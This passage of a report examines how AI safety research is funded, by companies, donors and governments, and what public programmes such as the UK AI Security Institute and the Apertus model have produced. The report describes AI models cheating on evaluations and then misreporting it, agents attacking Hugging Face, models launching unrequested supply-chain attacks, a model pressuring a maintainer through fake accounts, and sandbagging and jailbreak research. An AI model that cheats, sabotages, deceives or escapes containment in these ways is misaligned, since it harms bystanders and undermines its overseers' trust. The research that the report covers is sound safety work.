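OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI has not published how much of the promised compute the team received. Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026), a Chinese commentary, lists two more teams that OpenAI has closed, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. The closures make OpenAI's safety spending harder to track, but they don't prove that OpenAI cut it, because a company can close a team and keep its staff on similar work.

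### What companies publish

Publications are easier to count than spending. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company did not get full credit for a paper written mostly by academics. On this measure, companies produced the equivalent of 1,272 papers, of which 255, or 20%, were about safety and reliability. The academic institutions in the study produced the equivalent of 3,140 papers, of which 438, or 14%, were about safety and reliability.

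Companies therefore devoted a larger share of their published work to safety than universities did, which is evidence against the claim that companies won't do safety research. But they have a commercial reason to keep secret their methods for making models more capable, and less reason to hide most safety findings. If they published half of their safety research and a tenth of the rest, safety would make up a much larger share of their papers than of their research. This might partly explain why safety's share of papers is so much higher than its share of Anthropic's research compute. The two figures also cover different companies and years, and some safety papers need little compute.

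Companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing models. They consistently gave little attention to policy, the traits of models and the risks that appear after release. Research on the safety and reliability of AI agents was absent. Sixteen months after the count ended, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Companies may well have done more work on agents since the count, but they were already preparing to sell agents while publishing very little about how to keep them safe.

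More recently, Anthropic published an interpretability paper in July 2026 on a "global workspace", a term from psychology for information that many mental processes can use at once. In August it published a study of automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do alignment research. If such systems became reliable, progress in safety research would depend less on the supply of trained people and more on the supply of compute, which would increase the companies' advantage over universities.

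### Choices under commercial pressure

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safety measures in place. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to Huxiu, the company explained that the boundaries were blurrier than it had expected, so a rigid rule for pausing was unworkable. Huxiu finds this partly reasonable but asks why Anthropic had emphasized the promise so much if the boundaries were always unclear.

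Anthropic's new position is more cautious about acting alone. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own AI development, which comes close to admitting that competition limits what it will do for safety.

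Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the company by listing expensive decisions it has made. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list includes delaying a powerful model, blocking many questions about biology, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and publishing extensive reports on its models. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

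Most items on the list are evidence that Anthropic will give up sales, which is different from paying for research. The list also includes a contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion, far more than any public safety budget, but such a fund can pay for many things besides safety research.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training and moved staff to safety work, its most visible response to pressure. It later shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pauses like these are hard to fake because the company loses time while its rivals carry on. But they followed a public failure, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI would spend money to prevent a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet. Engineers who secure a company's own systems also aren't necessarily doing research that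 others can use.

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, called it by far the most responsible developer but said competition would push the whole industry to cut corners. His opinion deserves some weight because he resigned two months before he would have received his first shares, though he had worked at the company for only four months.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November added shareholders who may want quicker profits. Lawyers told NPR that this could affect decisions such as delaying a risky model, but ordinary shareholders have little power over such decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance profit against the public benefit. A trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says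 its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that investors must simply trust the founders. This arrangement may help safety research because shareholders can't easily force the founders to cut it, though they can't force them to increase it either.

Because of the listing, the company is also losing allies in the safety movement that helped to create it, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

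### What donors pay for

The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

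Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Of that, $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution will spend the money on researchers and compute, but not on large training runs. It says it will pay well above academic salaries but won't match the shares that AI companies offer. It had nearly 30 staff a couple of months after it started, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

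Coefficient Giving has also recently backed two established groups. Redwood Research, one of whose researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will receive $68 million over three years.

The next table puts donors and companies beside the public budgets described earlier.

| Who pays | Rough amount a year | What the figure covers |
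|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | New commitments in 2026, some of which last several years |
| Anthropic | $0.8–1 billion | Compute for safety research only, estimated from one week |
| US government | $190 million | Safety's estimated share of federal AI research |
| UK AI Security Institute | $120 million | Whole budget, if spread over four years |
| CAISI | $10 million | Whole budget |

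The amounts are not strictly comparable, because Coefficient Giving's commitments overstate what researchers will spend in a single year and the Anthropic estimate leaves out salaries. Even so, Coefficient Giving now commits about five times as much each year to AI safety research as the US government seems to spend on it.

Other donors are smaller. The research group FAR.AI secured over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) reports that ten foundations have pledged $500 million over five years to a coalition called Humanity AI. The coalition aims to protect people's interests as AI spreads through daily life, so probably only some of the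 money will go to safety research.

Companies also fund outside researchers. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a global fund. That is less than two hours of OpenAI's revenue at its autumn 2026 rate. OpenAI also accepted in the announcement that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe.

More money may not produce much more research right away. Coefficient Giving says that it is limited mainly by its own staff's time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. But it also expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Public money could pay for some of the proposals it rejects. The foundation has also hired Caleb Watney, who asked Congress for research funding in 2023, to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

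#### Donations that depend on AI share prices

A field that relies on one donor is vulnerable. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz has a fortune of about $11 billion and the couple's foundation holds roughly another $10 billion. They could therefore keep giving for many years, but they also give to other causes, and the largest share of their donations so far has gone to global health.

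Tuna and Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. They moved the stake, later worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that any large profit would go to philanthropy. They no longer gain personally from the stake, but the money available for their donations still rises with Anthropic's share price.

Future donations may depend much more on AI companies. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection covers all causes and assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both list their shares. Anthropic has now done so, and its employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity. If they gave 1% of it to safety research, that would be $2.3 billion.

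Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. This is a better argument for public funding than the claim that donors have too little money. If AI share prices collapsed, companies would have less to spend on safety and their employees and early investors would have less to give away, so researchers who lost one source of funding would probably find the other shrinking too. A government grant programme could continue, unless politicians cut it for other reasons.

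### Laboratories funded by investors

Investors have put far more money than donors into new research laboratories that say they care about safety. Singh cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 such "neolabs", which were founded over two years and together raised $23 billion. Most of that money isn't for safety research, and some of the laboratories are mainly trying to make AI more capable or easier to customise. Fewer than 35% of them have released a commercial product.

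Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has the clearest safety aim. It says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. It plans to make AI more capable while keeping safety ahead. The company has raised a reported $8 billion, 50 times Resolution's grant. It may do a lot of safety research, but the total doesn't show how much because the money also pays for making AI more capable.

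Investors eventually want a return, so a laboratory that discovered how to control a superintelligent system would have a strong commercial reason to keep at least part of the method secret. Only slightly more than half of the 29 neolabs have published any code. The $8 billion shows that investors will pay for safety research when it comes with a chance of owning a very valuable product, but not that they would pay for findings everyone can use.

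Classing such companies as safety research can be misleading, as Anthropic's history shows. Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021 to develop AI systems that people could better understand and control. Five years later, it still does that research, but it also runs a $1 trillion business.

### The gaps, and how to measure them

Large AI companies fund research well when it improves their products or protects them from embarrassment. Such research includes alignment methods that make a model more useful, tests before release, and defences for their own systems. Interpretability is a partial exception, since Anthropic has paid for it for years and published results that its rivals can use. Companies have published much less about AI agents or about what happens after a model is released.

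AI companies may also neglect theory. Resolution argues that their programmes, which mostly learn by experimenting on models, are unlikely to give anyone good reason for confidence before the companies train a superintelligence. It wants to combine mathematical theory with experiments, and to use AI to speed up both. Resolution has an interest in saying this, because it raises money for the alternative, and it admits that all of its bets could fail. But companies might leave such work to others because it is so likely to fail. Coefficient Giving's grant now provides some funding for it.

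Better disclosure would show how much difference public money would make. The most useful figure would be the share of compute that each company uses for safety research over a full year, under a published definition. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool and doesn't assess it by individual workload, so the company would have to change its record-keeping to report this figure. It would also need a rule for classifying research that makes models both safer and more capable.

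Companies could also publish how many full-time safety researchers they employ and what those researchers cost. A list of the safety projects that managers rejected for lack of staff or compute would be more revealing, because it would show which safety work companies could do but choose not to. Some of those projects would be bad ideas, and others would reveal commercial secrets, so an independent auditor might have to read the full list and publish a summary.

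Six AI and chip companies have accepted independent audits of their internal controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety, or specify whether that compute should be diverted from serving customers or from capability research. The auditors could at least report how much compute a company uses for safety.

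## What publicly funded safety research has produced

Most public money for AI safety research is too recent to have produced many results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023, has the longest record. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models but had shared its results mostly with officials and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published much more in 2026.

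### What the British institute found

Many of AISI's 2026 findings concern how well models can break into computer networks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network. Capturing it requires 32 steps and takes a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. By May, a newer version of the model had succeeded in six of ten attempts and had also captured a second network, which the earlier version had failed to do.

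AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving by tracking the length of the hacking tasks they complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that the next two models improved faster still. Only six of the test tasks were eight hours or longer, and the newest models completed almost all of them, so the tests could no longer measure the full extent of those models' abilities.

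AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with modern defences and no planted weakness. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had got in on all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost at $168. The test had no human defenders, the model's usual safeguards were off, and a misconfigured router gave it a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, while warning that the result didn't prove AI could break into any well-defended network.

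Companies also test their own models for hacking skills, but AISI has the advantage that it can give several companies' models the same test and has no product to sell. In July it reported that five leading models, each tested in 475 runs, all cheated, for example by looking up answers online or getting round network restrictions. The more capable models were no more likely to cheat. When asked, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unrequested supply-chain attacks, which hide malicious code in software that other people rely on. It did so in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web.

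AISI also published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The estimate is useful to governments because safeguards on a closed model can delay misuse only until open models catch up.

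It is harder to show that this work has made AI safer. The UK government says companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which works against a model's safety rules in general, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The testers still got past the protections of every system they tested. The companies built those safeguards, and nobody knows how much weaker they would be without AISI.

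AISI's free software may stay useful longer than its findings because anyone can use it on future models. In 2024, AISI released Inspect, a toolkit for testing language models. It has since added a library for experiments on controlling AI agents and a test of whether agents can break out of isolated environments.

In July 2026, AISI discovered that during its hacking tests, models had acted against people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. It published a report on the incident, tightened its security and investigated why the model had behaved that way. Public ownership evidently doesn't prevent the kind of containment failure that OpenAI had the same month.

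### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest grant programme pays outside researchers to work on alignment. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million as more partners joined, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The partners include Canadian and Australian public bodies, charitable funders, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the total, so the funding is not purely public.

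AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which the UK government says are in eight countries. The average grant is £450,000, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get computing power and regular advice from an AISI scientist.

One grant supports LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals. Another grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information affect people's incentives. They are asking whether developers could influence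 an AI system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

AISI announced the grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research. The programme has at least brought in economists and mathematicians who might otherwise have worked on something else. Recruiting them may be more valuable than any single project, because experienced researchers are scarce.

### The American record

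The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded safety mainly through ordinary research grants. Its clearest dedicated programme was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it ran with Coefficient Giving. The first awards, in 2023, totalled $10.9 million. The programme funded research on how to guarantee that systems that learn from data, such as those controlling robots or vehicles, stay within stated safety limits even in unfamiliar conditions. The results are spread across academic papers on quite different machines, so it is hard to say what the programme achieved as a whole.

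DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 that cost tens of millions of dollars. About a dozen teams built systems that explained their decisions, then tested them on thousands of people. A retrospective by the programme's managers, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), reported that people preferred systems that gave explanations. It also reported that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, but improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. Complicated explanations could make performance worse.

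That programme dealt mostly with image recognition and robots and ended before ChatGPT, but some of the work it supported was close to today's interpretability research. For example, in *GAN Dissection* (2019), David Bau and colleagues found units in an image generator that corresponded to trees, and could remove trees from a picture by switching those units off.

In June 2026 DARPA and the NSF announced AI Forge, a successor of sorts, with help from the US testing centre CAISI. It covers interpretability, resistance to attack, and control of AI systems. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for such a programme a year earlier, and eight frontier AI companies attended a workshop in January 2026 to help choose research problems, according to DARPA (2026). Griffin (2026), in the grants company blog post *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, gives project sizes of $750,000 to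 $3 million. In June the agencies were still asking universities for information, so AI Forge has no research results to assess.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that companies neglect many national security problems because solving them has no immediate commercial use. But the agency also expects the research to help industry adopt AI faster, which would give companies some commercial reason to fund it themselves.

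### Grants, prizes, institutes and free compute

| Instrument | Speed | Who loses if the research fails | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Weeks or months before work starts | The funder | Researchers with time to write applications |
| Prize | Slow to design, then open for months or years | The entrants | Anyone who can afford to work unpaid |
| In-house institute | Slow to set up, then quick to take on a new question | The government | People willing to accept public pay |
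| Free compute | Quick once the machines exist | The government loses machine time, the researcher loses labour | Researchers who already have a salary |

Grant programmes vary a lot in speed. AISI's Challenge Fund aims to decide within about eight to ten weeks, while the Alignment Project took nearly seven months from launch to awards. Coefficient Giving agreed its much larger grant to the nonprofit Resolution in six weeks, though it had one applicant to assess, not 800. The Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on agreed milestones, according to AISI's *Grants*. New nonprofits with no savings may be unable to cover salaries while they wait, as a university can.

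An in-house institute can change direction within days. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its tests the same month, before a grant committee could have chosen a team. But an institute's staff tend to share ideas about what matters, while 60 outside teams can each make different mistakes.

Prizes work best when the winner is easy to identify. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and repair software flaws. The organisers planted flaws in real programs and counted how many each system found and fixed. Together, the finalists found more than three-quarters of the planted flaws and 18 others that were already in the programs.

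#### What would an interpretability prize reward?

A prize for "explaining how a frontier model works" would need a test of whether an explanation is right. Asking entrants to predict how the model will answer new questions would not be enough, because a team could win by training a second model to imitate the first, without understanding how either one works.

Organizers of a safety competition could plant a secret in a model, as DARPA planted flaws in programs, and ask entrants to find it. AISI tried something similar in its auditing games for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs badly on a test to hide what it can do. One team trained some models to sandbag, and another tried ten detection methods but could not reliably tell these models from ones that were simply weak. Training a model on one correct example brought out hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest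 models too, which produced false alarms.

A contest to find a secret planted in a model is fair because the organisers know the answer. It might not reward interpretability, though, because entrants could win by retraining the model or questioning it cleverly without learning how it works. The organisers could forbid those methods, but if they want to catch deceptive models, they should accept any method that wins. A planted secret may also be easier to find than a bad habit a model picks up in ordinary training.

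A series of small prizes would be safer than one large one. The organisers could plant a different kind of secret each year, keep part of the test hidden, and pay extra for methods that also work on a model the entrants have never seen. Grants are better for the earlier stage, when researchers are still working out what counts as a good explanation.

### Access to frontier models

Academics with public grants usually can't examine a frontier model's internals, which limits what they can find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

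AISI has better access to AI models than most academics do. Companies let it test models before release and with safeguards turned off. They do this by agreement, though, and probably would not give 60 grant holders the same access.

Open-weight models partly solve the problem of access. In 2024 the NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers use shared machines to run experiments on the internals of large open-weight models. If such models are only four to seven months behind the frontier, as AISI found for hacking, researchers can study systems not very different from the most advanced ones. The gap may be larger for other skills, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that even at hacking, the best open-weight model in July scored less than half as much as the leading US models on one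 hard test. Researchers also can't use open-weight models to study how a particular company trains, monitors and protects its own models. Lack of access is therefore a strong objection to paying academics to check a company's safety claims, but a much weaker one to paying them for general research on how models work.

### Keeping staff

AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even though it pays far less than frontier companies do. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered up to about £145,000, which is high for a British civil servant. The work seems to make up for some of the pay gap, because few other employers can offer early access to several companies' models.

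AISI does not always keep its staff. Geoffrey Irving was its chief scientist when it launched the Alignment Project. By autumn 2026 he was running Resolution with money from a donor rather than an AI company, and his research is still meant for the public. A tester who leaves for OpenAI may also make its models safer, but the institute then has to train a replacement.

Raising public salaries would help, but if the number of qualified people is fixed in the short run, each person one employer hires is unavailable to the others. Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found that a significant part of any increase in US research spending went into higher pay for existing scientists, and that ignoring this could lead economists to overstate the effect of the spending by 30–50%. The problem may be worse in AI safety because the field is small.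 Paying for doctoral students and career changers, as some of the grants do, adds researchers to the field instead of bidding for existing ones.

### Research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also helps companies build stronger models. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford have a grant from the Alignment Project to study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's numerical values during training. They want to make training more predictable so that developers can steer a model away from unsafe behaviour, but they will also test whether a technical change can make training faster and improve performance.

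Explainable AI had a similar side effect. Its managers found that making a system easier to explain often improved its performance. Publishing attacks carries a different risk, because criminals can exploit them before companies use them to repair their safeguards. In February 2026, for example, AISI described an automated way of producing jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems.

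Nobody has measured how much publicly funded safety research has sped up AI, and the amount of funding is a poor guide. The four big technology firms spend £27 million on capital projects in less than half an hour, which suggests the effect is small, but reinforcement learning from human feedback also began as inexpensive alignment research.

Because the risk varies so much between projects, it is a better reason to choose projects carefully than to withhold funding from the field. A test that detects cheating by a model does much less to help its developer make it more powerful than a faster training method does. Funders could ask applicants whether they expect their work to do more for safety or for capabilities, and could delay publishing an attack until companies have had time to respond.

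### Whether public money replaces private money

There is no good study of crowding out in AI safety research. The best evidence comes from medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has kept records of its grants for decades.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared researchers who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have been about equally good. Winning a grant, worth about $1.7 million on average, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect to many of the unsuccessful applicants finding money elsewhere.

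*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) examined how NIH funding affects patenting by companies. Quirks in how the NIH ranks applications mean that some research areas receive more money than others that are just as promising. The study compared such areas and found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. This suggests that the companies did not offset the public funding by cutting their own research by the same amount.

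The two results are compatible because a good applicant who loses one grant can often find another, but more money for a whole field still produces more research. Subsidies paid directly to companies have a more mixed record. About a third of the studies reviewed in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole, 2000) found that public money replaced private spending on balance.

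For AI safety, this suggests that grants to well-known groups are the most likely to replace other money. LawZero had already raised about $30 million from donors before it won its Alignment Project grant, so it might have done the work anyway, whereas Bergemann and Morris had no obvious alternative donor. The risk of replacing other money has also grown since the programme began. In *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Transformer calculated in 2025 that the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, had given only about $12 million the year before to technical alignment and oversight projects, a small part of what it committed to AI safety and security. Its commitments have since grown several times over.

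The Challenge Fund gives priority to work that would not otherwise happen, but this is a weak safeguard because applicants know what answer to give. AISI could learn more about whether the work it funds would have happened anyway by following the 41 Alignment Project proposals it shortlisted and rejected. If 20 of them went ahead at full size with other funding, perhaps half of the 60 winners would have done so without AISI's money. The comparison would be rough, because the winners were presumably better and would have found it easier to attract donors. But it would cost very little and provide the first real evidence on crowding out in this field.

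### Programmes that stopped or changed course

Governments often change their plans before the research is finished. Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of promised public computing projects in August 2024, then restored much of the money in June 2025. When the AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. In February 2026 the government said a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August, AISI was saying on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

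The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical proofs that an AI system will behave safely. In November 2025 it shifted the emphasis towards tools for producing proofs about software more generally. The programme's director told ARIA (2025) that his leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall with mathematically proven security. This is narrower than a guarantee about AI, but it is more likely to work, because DARPA had shown a decade earlier that proofs could make software much harder to hack. Funders should be free to change their programmes like this as they learn more.

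Politics has disrupted the American programmes more. In spring 2025 the NSF cancelled more than 1,000 grants, mostly on diversity and misinformation. In June the government renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek that autumn reflected these priorities. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading US models to obey malicious instructions. But the Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", and Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* points out that the evaluation's claim about cost compared a huge DeepSeek model with a small American one.

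In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, but a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still appeared on AISI's website in July. Working with a foreign partner may therefore keep some results public when one government stops publishing them. It can't protect grant holders from a lapse in funding. A doctoral student needs funding for four years or more, so a university that doubts a programme will reopen has good reason not to hire one.

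## What government-backed AI models have achieved

Publicly funded models are easier to judge than publicly funded safety research, because anyone can run the same tests on them as on companies' models. About 1,000 researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released the first large one, BLOOM, in July 2022. French public bodies gave the project several months of computing time, worth an estimated €3 million, on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters (the numerical values set during training), slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3, and could write in 46 human languages. Anyone could download it under a licence that banned some harmful uses.

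BLOOM matched GPT-3 in size but not in quality. In a Stanford University comparison later that year, it was less accurate on mostly English tasks than the original GPT-3, which was two years older. ChatGPT came out four months after BLOOM and was far easier to use. BLOOM was still useful to researchers because the team documented its work thoroughly, including the electricity used in training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts this at about 433,000 kilowatt-hours. That would supply about 120 European homes for a year.

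### Apertus

Apertus, a Swiss large language model, began as a test of whether the country's new public supercomputer, Alps, could be used to train such a model. Alps had nearly 11,000 advanced chips. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, led the work with the national supercomputing centre. They also wanted to show that developers could respect the owners of their training data without giving up much performance.

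*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. It left out websites that, by January 2025, had asked AI companies' crawlers to stay away, including older copies of those sites. It also excluded some words from the scoring during training to keep the model from memorizing long passages, which worked even for passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

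Few models are this open. The team published the weights, the training code, earlier versions saved during training, and the scripts to rebuild the dataset. An outsider who suspects a bias can therefore look for its source in the training data, which is impossible with most open-weight models.

The main training run for the larger version of Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours and 5 million kilowatt-hours, nearly 12 times as much electricity as BLOOM. The developers of Olmo 3.1, an American open model, reported costs of about $2 per chip-hour. At that price the Apertus run would cost $12 million, which the four big technology firms together spend on capital projects in about nine minutes. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a model, including failed runs and experiments, takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing power of the final run, which would make the total $14–48 million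 before salaries.

The published funding covers the whole research programme, not just Apertus. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the programme started with more than 10 million chip-hours, and the body that oversees the two universities added 20 million Swiss francs.

The next table compares the 70-billion-parameter version with four other models anyone can download. Llama is from Meta and Gemma from Google. OLMo is from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, and EuroLLM is a European public project. The scores are percentages from tests that the Apertus team ran.

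| Test | Apertus 70B | EuroLLM 22B (preview) | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, in English | 69.6 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| General knowledge, in many languages | 62.7 | 56.9 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 75.3 |
| Common sense, in many languages | 55.3 | 48.1 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 71.0 |
| School maths problems | 77.6 | 75.5 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 90.4 |
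| Competition maths | 30.8 | 38.0 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 71.1 |
| Programming tasks solved within ten attempts | 73.0 | 75.2 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 89.3 |

In the comparison, Apertus came first only on common sense across languages. Llama, which Meta had released nine months earlier, did better on questions about Switzerland. The comparison leaves out the top paid models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month before Apertus. The Swiss AI Initiative's website, *Apertus*, calls the model competitive with the top open models of its size. That is fair for some multilingual tasks but not for maths, programming or general knowledge.

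Respect for data owners doesn't fully explain the gap. OLMo's developers also publish their training data, and their model clearly beat Apertus on English knowledge and maths with less than half as many parameters. But OLMo concentrates on English, and it did worse than Apertus on all three tests of other languages or Swiss knowledge. The Apertus team points out that most rival models had extra training on problems with answers a computer can check, which Apertus had not yet had. This probably explains much of the gap in maths and programming, but not why Llama did better on Swiss knowledge.

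#### Who uses it

A few weeks after the release, some users called Apertus unusable and said it got basic questions wrong. By September 2026, people had downloaded it more than four million times, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr*. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times without building anything. The head of the Apertus community knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions, but acknowledged that their practical benefit was still unclear.

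The Canton of Ticino, where the official language is Italian, has to translate many confidential documents. Its computer centre has installed an in-house translation tool based on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The Basel news site Bajour runs the model in its newsroom to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, often prefers Apertus for translation, especially between Switzerland's four national languages or when documents are sensitive. These users want a model they can run themselves for work with text, and they don't need it to be good at competition maths.

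Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can also process images and audio, and its developers say it is better at reasoning and following instructions. The supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) quotes one of the project's leaders as saying it was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

### SEA-LION

Singapore's government began work on SEA-LION in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. It mainly wanted its own researchers to learn to train language models. Meta's first Llama, the best free model in early 2023, had a licence that ruled out commercial use, so the team trained two small models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

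The team then changed its approach. By the second version, several companies were releasing models that anyone could use commercially, and training from scratch at the new scale was beyond the team's means. But the companies' models had seen little Khmer, Burmese or Lao. The team took these models and trained them further on text from the region. This costs much less than starting again, as the figures from Lu and colleagues show:

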